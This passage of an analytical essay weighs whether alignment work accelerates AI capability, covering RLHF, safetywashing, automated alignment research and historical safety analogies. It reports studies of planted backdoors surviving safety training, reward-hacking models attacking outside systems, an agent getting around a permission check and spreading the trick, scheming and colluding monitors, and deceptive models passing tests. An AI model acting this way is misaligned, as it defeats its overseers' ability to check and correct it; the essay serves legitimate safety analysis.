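Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work developing RLHF at OpenAI. He argued that researchers need basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also train models on expensive human judgments. He added that nobody could test predictions about how the simple version would fail until somebody built it.

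Christiano thought the harm from RLHF was small. He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it affected their revenue. Without it, he thought, people would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

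One commenter on the post thought RLHF had sped up AI development much more than Christiano estimated. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and the commenter credited it with about $10 billion of extra AI investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, easy access and a stronger underlying model. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the commenter estimated 8 to 16. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others replied to the commenter that Microsoft might simply have trained it badly.

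*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the excuse that others would have done the work anyway. Few people worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, so a useful idea could stay obscure for years. For example, a small group around the game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps, a few years before it spread. The essay also argues that small early gains compound and that many small accelerations by alignment researchers would add up.

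The compounding argument is weaker than it sounds. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, if capability grows exponentially, an early gain brings every later date forward only by the time the field would have taken to make the same gain. If *k* is 0.1 per month, as in the earlier example of Lermen's model, a 1 percent gain saves about three days whether the deadline is next year or in ten years, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. However, ChatGPT also attracted investors and rivals, which can raise *k* itself. A permanent 2 percent rise in *k* would bring a level of capability that was ten years away about ten weeks closer. The critics therefore have a better case if they base it on investment.

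Later evidence, including Forethought's high ranking of the method, also suggests that RLHF's effect on capability was substantial. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a study in which RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved the test results of models with 13 and 52 billion. The benefits to safety are harder to estimate. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models like GPT-3, so researchers could have waited. He had expected work on debate to give interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. So even in hindsight, nobody can say whether RLHF met the condition g > r · h.

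### Safety scores that rise with capability

The condition is hard to apply partly because some measures of safety also measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this was. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the benchmarks to spread the models' scores as widely as possible. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks.

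| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to human preferences | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts that try to get around the rules | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Better conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Less agreement with the user's mistakes | −67% |
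| WMDP biosecurity | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability while tests of conduct may not, but they warn against assuming this without checking. Two standard measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with capability of 96 and 20 percent.

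These correlations show that a company could improve several of its safety scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress in safety "safetywashing", and they advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that training larger models won't solve by itself. Because the correlations compare different models, they can't show that a given piece of alignment work raised capability.

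Newer studies find that capability poorly predicts safe behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that larger models were at first more aware of risks, but that further increases in size could undo this gain by making them too eager to help. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

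The results also depend on which models and tests researchers choose. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding this behavior was −0.44 across 21 models but −0.16 across 40. Three agent-safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. On one test, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models.

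If alignment work makes models more capable, the extra capability may do little to make them safer. But researchers can also improve safety directly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict.

Canale measured how much more of this training larger models need. In a pilot study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. The effort needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew with an exponent of 0.48, so a model ten times larger needs about three times as much. For sycophancy the estimate was 0.89, or nearly eight times as much, but it was too uncertain for Canale to draw a conclusion. In Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the effort for both false answers and risky attitudes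 also grew more slowly than model size. These are small experiments, and Canale makes no claim about frontier systems.

### Less slop, faster progress

Some researchers would accept faster capability progress in exchange for AI that makes fewer convincing mistakes. Demski makes this case in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, starting from fellow alignment researcher John Wentworth's argument that the most likely route to disaster is slop, meaning AI output that looks good but is wrong, rather than scheming. For example, a laboratory might ask its AI how to align a much more powerful system, get a convincing but false solution, and go ahead.

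Demski found that models such as Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1 often assumed what they were supposed to prove when they tried to write new proofs. Later models are much better at mathematics, but he worries that AI may become convincing faster than it becomes correct. He wants systems that apply what they know in every relevant context, correct their mistakes instead of defending them, and recognise the limits of their knowledge.

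Demski imagines that someone finds a way to make a language model use its knowledge consistently. If the discoverer keeps the method secret, a later model persuades everyone to adopt inadequate safety measures, and humanity dies out. If the discoverer publishes it, AI advances faster, but the later model assesses its own safety proposals realistically. Demski compares publishing the method to giving a reckless teenager magic shoes that improve running speed, reaction time and wisdom. The teenager might reach a cliff sooner but is more likely to stop in time.

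Critics reply that an AI that produces slop is just a weak AI. In their view, current systems mainly lack a correct understanding of complex subjects, which dangerous systems will have, so reducing slop would speed up everything and leave the world less time to prepare. One critic adds that if AI gives bad advice about safety, its ideas for improving itself should be bad too. Demski answers that a laboratory can quickly test whether such an idea helps in the short term, while long-term faults may take years to appear. An AI could therefore improve itself for some time without becoming reliable about long-term effects.

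One supporter in the discussion hoped that some work could bring AI that is useful for safety three days closer for each day it brings dangerous AI closer, while a critic thought the ratio was one to one. Suppose useful AI is 900 days away and dangerous AI is 1,000 days away, which leaves 100 days to use the useful AI to prepare for the dangerous AI. If the work brings dangerous AI 10 days closer, this period would grow to 120 days at three to one. At one to one, it would stay at 100 days and start 10 days sooner.

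The earlier cost calculation suggests that at least one remedy for slop, honest reporting of failures, could help safety research more than capability research, because honesty saves most when results are expensive to check. Suppose a person has to check safety results, an automatic test can check capability results, and an agent that succeeds 36 percent of the time starts flagging all its failures. At the earlier prices, safety research becomes about 2.6 times as productive, while capability research becomes only about 6 percent more productive. The prices are invented, and the agent has to recognise its failures, which is hardest in the conceptual work that worries Demski. But honesty doesn't always require a stronger model. Yang and colleagues made models much more honest just by no longer pressing them to finish impossible tasks.

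Demski's broader proposal, to make AI reason better in general, is more vulnerable to the critics' objection. He accepts that the proposal depends on how laboratories behave. If they would ignore an AI's warning that it wasn't safe to proceed, he thinks sharing almost any advance in capability with them would be a bad idea.

### Alignment that pays and alignment that doesn't

Developers make money from alignment that customers and staff notice every day, but they have much less reason to pay for alignment that matters only in a rare disaster. Suppose a common fault loses a company $500 million in sales each year, while a rare fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The rare fault costs the world an average of $1 billion a year. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so the rare fault costs them an average of only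 $100 million a year, and they would fix the common fault first.

This weakens the earlier result about trust. Suppose laboratories extend trust because of everyday good behaviour, while avoiding disaster depends on separate work on rare failures. If better everyday behaviour makes capability research 10 percent faster and changes nothing else, AI systems produce only 90 units of safety against rare failures, instead of 99, by the time C reaches 100. If their work on rare failures also goes 10 percent faster, they still produce 99. But in both cases human researchers, who add half a unit a month, have time to contribute only 42 units instead of 46, so the laboratory ends up less safe even though it extends more trust.

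The two kinds of alignment overlap somewhat, though. When Anthropic trained a model on environments that reward cheating, the model also attacked outside systems in simulations. A company that removes such environments to get more honest work may therefore prevent some severe failures too. Christiano also argues that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers, which researchers can study.

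But training for approval can also teach a model to hide its faults. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the argument that this training rewards whatever people find convincing, even if it deceives them. In an early experiment, people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

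In a more direct test in the pilot, Canale planted a backdoor in models of five sizes. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Training that used the trigger removed the behaviour within 128 to 256 examples, but general safety training without the trigger did not remove it at four of the five sizes. A planted backdoor may differ from a goal that a model develops by itself, but the result shows that ordinary safety training can leave a hidden fault in place.

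Canale also has a toy model in which the laboratory corrects every failure it can see, so its own measure of alignment stays at 100 percent. Hidden failures start at 10 percent of the total and, if the model's base exponent is one, reach about 21 percent once the AI is ten times larger. This share rises because Canale assumed that hidden failures grow fastest, so the model illustrates the danger but doesn't show that it exists. In a similar real case in 2026, Anthropic found severe misalignment after its audits before release had given no warning of it.

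Work on everyday alignment is more likely to prevent other alignment failures when they have the same cause as everyday ones, such as training that rewards cheating. It is more likely to hide those other failures when a model can behave well in daily use for the wrong reasons. A serious incident can also change what a company pays for, but only if the company survives it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had a commercial reason to prevent failures that had previously cost it little.

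### When is the speed-up worth it?

For a technique that improves the model directly, the condition is still g > r · h, but g should include only improvements that reduce the risk of severe failures. A higher helpfulness score may add a lot to h and almost nothing to g. Decisions to trust a model more should likewise be based on tests for severe failures, such as finding planted backdoors without knowing their triggers, and not only on good daily work.

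Safety research must also get its share of the extra speed. If better-aligned agents speed up safety and capability research equally, AI systems do as much safety research as before at each level of capability. But each level arrives sooner, so people have less time for their part of the work, including research whose steps must be done in order. The gain in alignment must be large enough to make up for that loss, or the laboratory must spend some of the time it saves waiting.

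Whether others would soon have made the same discovery matters less than the dispute over RLHF suggests. If a rival would have found a technique a year later, publishing it now does less harm, but it also brings the safety benefit forward by only a year. A researcher who discounts the harm for this reason should discount the benefit too.

By these conditions, training agents to admit their failures is a good candidate, because it probably helps most where results are hard to check. Improving AI's general reasoning is much riskier. It helps safety only if laboratories use the better reasoning on their hardest safety problems before they use it to build the next model, and stop if they find they aren't ready.

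## Must safety keep pace, or only reach a threshold?

If safety research gains less from better AI than capability research does, the consequences depend on whether safety must keep pace with capability or only reach a threshold. In the threshold framing, safety only has to reach a certain level before a certain capability arrives, so it can fall further behind capability every year and still get there in time. In the rate framing, safety must advance as fast as capability, because each stronger system can do more harm than the last and needs better safeguards.

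### One laboratory, two tests

In the two-stock model, if AI speeds up capability and safety research equally, safety (S) equals capability (C) minus 1. If the elasticity is 1.5 for capability research and 1 for safety research, S equals 2 × (√C − 1), which grows much more slowly. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when C reaches 100. A threshold test might require S to reach 50 before then. A rate test might require S to stay above 0.3 × C once AI is strong enough to do any harm.

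| | Equal elasticities | Lower elasticity for safety |
|---|---|---|
| S reaches 50 when | C = 51 | C = 676 |
| S is above 0.3 × C | from about C = 1.4 onward | only from about C = 1.5 to C = 30 |

The equal case passes both tests and the unequal case fails both. But the unequal case fails the threshold test only because the threshold is high. If 15 units of safety were enough, the laboratory would reach that level at C = 72. In the rate test, a lower standard only delays the failure. If S only had to stay above 0.1 × C, the laboratory would fail at about C = 360 instead of C = 30.

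The laboratory can meet the threshold with a single pause, stopping capability research just before C reaches 100 while its AI systems continue safety research. They add 5 units a month at that point, so they make up the missing 32 units in six to seven months. To pass the rate test, the laboratory has to slow capability research permanently, and by more as C grows. When C is 100, capability research can run at only a third of its normal speed, and when C is 10,000, at a thirtieth.

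### A steeper line

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, published in March, the computer scientist Barak (2026) gives a recent version of the rate framing. He wrote that models had become better aligned as they became more capable, including at following their developers' written specifications. But he thought the improvement was too slow for the higher stakes that come with more capable models. Dishonesty, reward hacking and weakness against deliberate attacks were still unsolved. Most of his technical research aims to make the "alignment line" steeper.

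Barak compares alignment with how much depends on it. The danger can grow even as alignment improves. For example, if a new model makes half as many serious mistakes, but people use it for work where each mistake does four times as much damage, the expected damage doubles.

Barak also rejects the idea that alignment is already good enough to leave the rest to an automated alignment researcher. He expects the work to take many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and large groups of agents, with AI helping, rather than one clever idea that such a researcher could supply. If companies waited for AI to solve the problem, they would meanwhile use it for more and more consequential work, including capability research, so the threshold would rise. He doesn't count on a pause either, since he considers it infeasible and isn't confident that governments would use the extra time wisely.

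Some of Barak's optimism may be out of date, because he wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He thought models had already passed the point where people could supervise them reliably, but that alignment was still improving because models could monitor each other. Such monitoring works only if the models don't scheme or collude. He saw no very significant signs of either, but warned that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

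### Align one researcher first

OpenAI once had a plan based on the threshold framing. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then using vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the project four years and 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. To align the first researcher, the team planned to have AI help people judge AI's work, automate the search for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests could detect them. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said in an interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the final step would be to ask the automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence.

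*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* describes a circular problem with this plan, because developers need to align the automated researcher before it can tell them how to align AI. One answer is bootstrapping, in which developers use existing methods to align a first system that then helps improve those methods. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* objects that a human-level alignment researcher is already an artificial general intelligence. If so, the dangerous capability might arrive with the researcher, leaving developers no time to use the researcher.

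According to *What is superalignment?*, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers left. But others have developed the idea further. Carlsmith distinguishes between the capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI a developer has built, and the safety range, which is the levels of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The frontier has to stay within the range. In the rate test above, each unit of S makes about 3.3 units of C safe. When S is 18, the range ends at 60, so a system with C at 100 is far outside it.

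This sounds like the rate framing, but Carlsmith also proposes a threshold of safely automating alignment research at the level of the best human experts. He argues that people could probably reach this threshold more easily than they could align superintelligence by themselves, and would then have much more labour for the remaining work. People could also keep checking the work.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses handing AI systems virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks, and making strategic decisions. Redwood Research would do this with systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Even systems no smarter than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. Redwood Research considers a rushed handover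 hugely risky and would much prefer to gain more time first.

### How much work fits in before the danger?

For these plans to work, AI systems need enough time for safety research between the handover and the arrival of systems too capable to control. In the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a rough estimate for a company that spends 5 percent of its resources on preventing an AI takeover and never slows down. Once AI can do all the safety research, that 5 percent might be enough to run more than 100,000 agents, each working 40 times as fast as a person. If a lasting solution takes 20 years of sequential work at human speed, the agents would need half a year.

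Greenblatt thought it about 65 percent likely that capability would become overwhelming (three standard deviations higher, on his scale) within that half-year. But he also expected safety research to speed up as better agents took over, so he cut the time needed to about 0.05 years, or 18 days, and put the chance of success at around 80 percent.

This estimate assumes that the company has already aligned the AI that takes over the safety research. Greenblatt guessed that companies would fail to do this about 70 percent of the time if they divided their safety effort as he expected, and about 25 percent of the time if they divided it ideally. He later called part of the 70 percent estimate too pessimistic. Even so, by his figures, most of the risk comes before the handover, unless companies divide their safety effort much better than he expected.

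Greenblatt called the modelling poor. A critic pointed out that his earlier example had a million AIs working for 100 years each, 50 times the labour in the new one. Greenblatt replied that a difference of this size was within his margin of error. Another commenter noted that slow capability progress might be less reassuring than it seems. If progress is slow because extra thinking achieves little, AI systems get more time for safety research, but extra thinking may achieve little there too.

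### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thinks total labour is the wrong measure. In his example, aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 are four 25-year projects that adding people can't speed up. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year projects, even if it also completes the other 900 person-years of work.

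A single total like S does not show this problem. A laboratory that had finished the 900 years would have done 90 percent of the work but could still be 25 years from the end. Soares expects long projects of this kind wherever researchers lack the right concepts. He gives the example of general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought. He also points to fields that had to wait for a new generation to replace flawed ideas.

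Faster AI weakens the objection because it speeds up work that has to be done in order. An agent that thinks 40 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in seven and a half months. But it would have to be good at conceptual research, where people find it especially hard to tell good work from bad. Long experiments and human decisions would still take as long as before. If these made up just one of the 25 years, the project would take about 19 months.

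### The last alignment work people do

Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that does it is the last alignment work people do. After that, the system is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. Conitzer allows one possible exception, in which the AI gets more human input by consulting faithful simulations of people. But nobody can build such simulations today, and a less faithful one would just be a learned model of people, like the one the AI would probably contain anyway.

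Conitzer doubts that people can do this last piece of work well, because they don't know what to prepare for. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from reducing security flaws to making sure that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members were imagining different outcomes: a much stronger version of today's AI, AI that runs factories and robots, and AI whose thinking people can't follow at all. In the third case, even a well-meaning AI couldn't usefully ask people what they wanted, just as you can't ask your dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

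Setting a threshold is hard without knowing which of these outcomes to expect. Conitzer thinks some automated alignment process is better than nothing if companies go ahead anyway, but that relying on it is a "Hail Mary".

His argument doesn't apply as long as people check the work and can change course, as they could in Carlsmith's proposal. Conitzer expects such oversight to become difficult, because the research may be too fast or too complex for people to follow. If people do stop overseeing the work, the first system has to be good enough for everything that comes later. How good it must be depends on whether its successors repair its flaws or add to them.

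### Inherited flaws

The generation-by-generation plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* requires the first agent not to be scheming. For each later agent, the team must judge whether it is scheming and whether people can check its research well enough to assess the next one. If each assessment is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 percent. A convincing but wrong assessment is more dangerous than failing to find a way to align the next agent, because the team knows about that failure and can stop.

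In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe how a single fault could spread. Suppose a coding agent gets around a permission check, earns a high score and stores the trick as a reusable skill. Other agents then use the skill, and a model trained on their work may learn the same trick. Deleting the original skill would then no longer remove the problem. Gong and colleagues also warn that similar faults in several descendants don't prove inheritance, because the faults may have a common cause. To tell whether a fault was inherited, researchers need records of what went into each system.

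Safety can also decline when there is no obvious fault to copy. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. The teacher sees an extra piece of text, and the student, which doesn't see it, learns to respond as the teacher would. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. Laboratories could use this method to improve a model without a stronger one.

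The team started with two open models of 14 billion parameters, which refused 20 harmful requests or answered them safely. They trained each model on its own responses to those requests, with extra text added. In one version, this text was just the word "Excellent". After repeated rounds, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26 to 94 percent in one model and from 31 to 97 percent in the other. The models remained as good at mathematics and following instructions, so a laboratory that tested only capability wouldn't have noticed. When the extra text told the model not to help, its safety stayed about the same or improved. But when a simulated user gave general positive feedback and accepted refusals, compliance still rose to as much as 64 percent. The problem was worse in larger models, up to the largest tested, at 32 billion parameters.

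Two details make this decline less worrying. Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't cause it, although the team could find harmless prompts that did. The models also misbehaved openly, so a lab that compared each new version with the original, as Zheng and colleagues' system does, should catch the problem early.

A fixed test is less useful if models learn to pass it without becoming safer. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats alignment testing as natural selection among models that pass on their values with small changes. In most of the simulations, the alignment strategy ended with deceptive models that scored highly but had poor values. Only combining better evaluators with tests that adapted to the models significantly improved all three of the study's measures, which included deception and true values. The simulated rules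 of inheritance are assumptions, but the result supports the view that safety must keep pace, since testing had to keep improving along with the models.

### Can alignment compound too?

Inheritance could also help safety, because a well-aligned AI researcher might align its successor better than people aligned the researcher. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a range of starting points from which AI systems make each successor more aligned, wiser and more competent at managing the situation. If such a range exists, the first system wouldn't have to be perfect.

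For example, suppose a system with *f* flaws produces a successor with *f*²/10 flaws. A system with fewer flaws is then better at repairing them.

| Flaws in the first system | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 43 | 185 |

The edge of the basin here is 10 flaws. The basin is a possible answer to Conitzer, since people's last alignment work only has to get the first system below the edge. But nobody knows where the edge is for real systems. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. It guesses that the chance of success is above 90 percent, given a good first system and a small to moderate lead (such as one month) over outside dangers. But its essay mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming.

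AI systems also need to do enough work to stay in the basin as capability grows. Redwood Research calls the ratio of this work to capability effort the "deference-goodness tax". The work could be negligible or as much as ten times the capability effort. In the unequal case, passing the rate test takes three times as much effort on safety as on capability when C is 100, and thirty times as much when C is 10,000. Reaching the threshold is therefore not enough if the tax keeps rising afterwards. Redwood Research expects the tax to become small eventually, as AI systems find safety methods that still work for more capable successors.

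To show how strongly safety would have to compound, we can let existing safety help with further safety research in the two-stock model:

dS/dt = m · C^b · S^c

The new exponent *c* is the elasticity of safety research to safety itself. The results below are for *a* = 1.5, *b* = 1 and both stocks starting at 1.

| *c* | S when C = 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | Safety falls behind |
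| 0.25 | 35 | Safety falls behind more slowly |
| 0.5 | 100 | Safety keeps pace |

Safety keeps pace if *c* is at least as large as the gap between *a* and *b*. The help that safety research gets from existing safety then makes up for the help it doesn't get from capability. Because *c* is a net effect, an aligned researcher first has to make up for safety discoveries getting harder to find.

There is little evidence yet on how large *c* is. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model supervises its own alignment training, starting from a written specification and a list of topics. It creates the tasks, the marking criteria and the rewards, and its alignment improves even in situations unlike those in its training. For this to compound, the better-aligned model would also have to be a better trainer. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 aligned a stronger model didn't compare models with different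 levels of alignment as researchers. A more direct test would be to give the same task to two versions of a model that differ in alignment but not in skill, and compare the successors they produce.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* points out two obstacles to this kind of compounding. Repairing one failure can make another worse, so Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten failures together. A failure may also be too rare or minor to measure in one generation but become dangerous in the next. The paper suggests training a model to predict each new generation's failures from what researchers knew about the previous one, using past generations as examples. If the predictions were accurate, a laboratory could work out what safety the next system needs before building it.

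## What do aviation, cars and other technologies show?

Jet travel and driving both became much safer as they grew. This could be because safety lets a technology grow, or because growth makes it safer, since a large industry can afford more engineers and has more accidents to learn from. The most useful cases for distinguishing these explanations are those where safety and growth did not increase together, as when regulators grounded an aircraft or companies declined to buy a safety device.

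### Aviation

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* gives their results:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

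The risk has roughly halved every ten years, which Barnett compares in MIT News to the steady doubling of computing power on chips. Airlines carried roughly 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the risk of the 1970s, almost 13,000 people would die per 4.5 billion boardings, or about 250 a week over a year. At the latest risk, about 330 would die in the whole year. Air travel probably could not have grown this much with a large crash almost every week.

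The trend has continued in recent years. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal accident rate for large jets fell by 60 percent from the previous decade to the most recent one, while departures rose by 22 percent. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), which also counts turboprops, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025.

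Groundings are better evidence of cause and effect. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in May 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in January and April 1954, and the authorities withdrew the aircraft. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a whole fuselage in a water tank until it split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal. A redesigned Comet began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, the same month as the larger Boeing 707, which far outsold it. De Havilland lost its lead because of the withdrawal, but passengers were soon flying on other companies' jets, and every manufacturer could use the investigators' findings.

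The Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the United States lifted its ban after 20 months. Until the MAX, each new generation of the 737 had been safer than the last. Boeing counts 1.76 hull losses (aircraft destroyed or beyond repair) per million departures for the first generation, 0.88 for the second and 0.16 for the third. The rate for the MAX is 0.27, entirely because of those two crashes.

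Safety determined whether these aircraft could fly, but it had much less effect on whether people flew at all, because airlines could use other aircraft.

### The air brake

A common argument for safety is that good brakes let a vehicle go faster, and railways are a good test of it. On early trains, brakemen ran along the roofs and turned a wheel on each car to slow it down. In 1869, George Westinghouse patented an air brake that the driver could control from the locomotive. According to HowStuffWorks, by 1873 he had a version that stored compressed air in a tank under each car and applied the brakes automatically if the cars separated.

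American railways voluntarily fitted air brakes to passenger trains, and by 1890 almost all passenger cars had them, but fewer than one in ten freight cars did. By then the companies had laid expensive steel rails on 80 percent of their track, so they weren't short of money or afraid of new technology. In 1893, Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers, which join cars without a worker standing between them. Railways had until August 1900 to comply.

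Danger does not appear to have been what limited the speed or length of freight trains. They were already getting heavier before the law took effect, because a railway could run longer trains by hiring more brakemen, and their average speed in 1910 was about the same as twenty years earlier. Even on the generous assumption that trains would have run a third slower without the two devices, the railways' rates in 1910 would have been only about 3 percent higher. The devices saved about $77 million that year, compared with about $479 million for steel rails. Faster trains saved little because a freight car spent only about 16 percent of its time in a moving train and the rest being loaded, being repaired or waiting in yards.

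This estimate leaves out what passengers would have paid to arrive sooner, and the much heavier trains after 1910 may have needed the new equipment. Western railways with steep mountain lines bought air brakes for freight trains before the law required them, because stopping the train was the limiting factor on those lines. Elsewhere the equipment mostly saved lives. Coupling accidents killed more than 400 American railway workers in 1893 and injured more than 11,000. By 1902 both numbers had fallen by more than half.

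There are two explanations for the delay in freight. The danger fell on workers rather than customers, so a safer freight train didn't attract more business. Freight cars also travelled over many companies' lines, so a railway that equipped its own cars with air brakes still had to run them in trains with other companies' cars that had none. If the second explanation is right, the delay was a coordination problem, and the devices could have been worth more to the industry than any one company could earn from them.

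### Cars came first, rules later

Americans drove about 55 billion miles in 1921 and about 926 billion in 1966, nearly 17 times as many. Road deaths rose from about 13,000 a year to about 51,000 over the same period. So cars became a mass technology while killing tens of thousands of people a year, without anyone having to prove they were safe first. Congress passed the first law on federal safety standards for cars in September 1966, and the first standards applied from 1968. In the 57 years after the law, mileage grew only about 3.5-fold.

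Cars are the strongest evidence in this section against the claim that a technology has to be safe to grow. Growth slowed after 1966, but the safety rules weren't necessarily the cause, since most American families already had a car. Driving did become safer before the rules, from about 24 deaths per 100 million miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, as roads, brakes and drivers improved, but people didn't wait for those improvements to buy cars. By 2023 the rate was 1.26.

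People accepted risks in cars that they probably wouldn't have accepted in aircraft, because drivers feel in control and road deaths usually come one or two at a time. The person who takes the risk also gets the benefit, at least when no pedestrian is involved. And no authority could ground every car after a crash. Distrust limits a technology's growth only if someone who distrusts it is able and willing to refuse it.

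### Spending safety on speed

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new rules hadn't reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required equipment, but Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number predicted from earlier trends and found almost no difference. He thought drivers in safer cars took more risks, so the rules saved some people inside the cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

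Suppose better brakes reduce the risk per mile by 20 percent, and the driver then goes fast enough to raise it by 25 percent. The risk per mile is the same as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), but the trip takes less time.

Later studies mostly found that drivers offset only part of the safety gain by taking more risks. Crandall and Graham (1984) found some riskier driving, but not enough to cancel the lives that the equipment saved. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws and found that belts saved lives, though fewer than officials had estimated, with no significant sign that belted drivers endangered others. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed drivers in Washington State and found no significant effect of airbags or antilock brakes on collisions or injuries, which they took to mean that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. It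 makes sense that drivers would offset better brakes more than belts, because only the brakes help them go faster, but the studies' different methods and periods may also explain the different results.

Peltzman's thesis is compatible with the claim that safety lets a technology grow, because both describe the same behaviour. If a railway uses better brakes to run faster trains, the added speed can cancel out the whole safety gain, so the railway grows and nobody is safer. The same can happen in AI research if a laboratory gives a model more unsupervised work because it makes fewer serious mistakes. Stronger evidence that trust speeds up research would make it more important for a laboratory to decide in advance how much of each safety gain to keep.

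### How much did accidents hold back nuclear power?

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that lost the public's trust and stopped growing. In the preliminary draft *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) find that growth in the number of plants fell immediately and permanently after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. The fall was concentrated in democracies, which had the most plants. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes their estimate that the world has 389 fewer plants as a result. About 440 reactors were operating at the time of the draft.

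Other sources date the decline earlier. According to DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, the number of new plants under construction had been falling since 1975. Forty percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the partial meltdown at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant in March 1979 (Hultman and Koomey, *Three Mile Island*, 2013).

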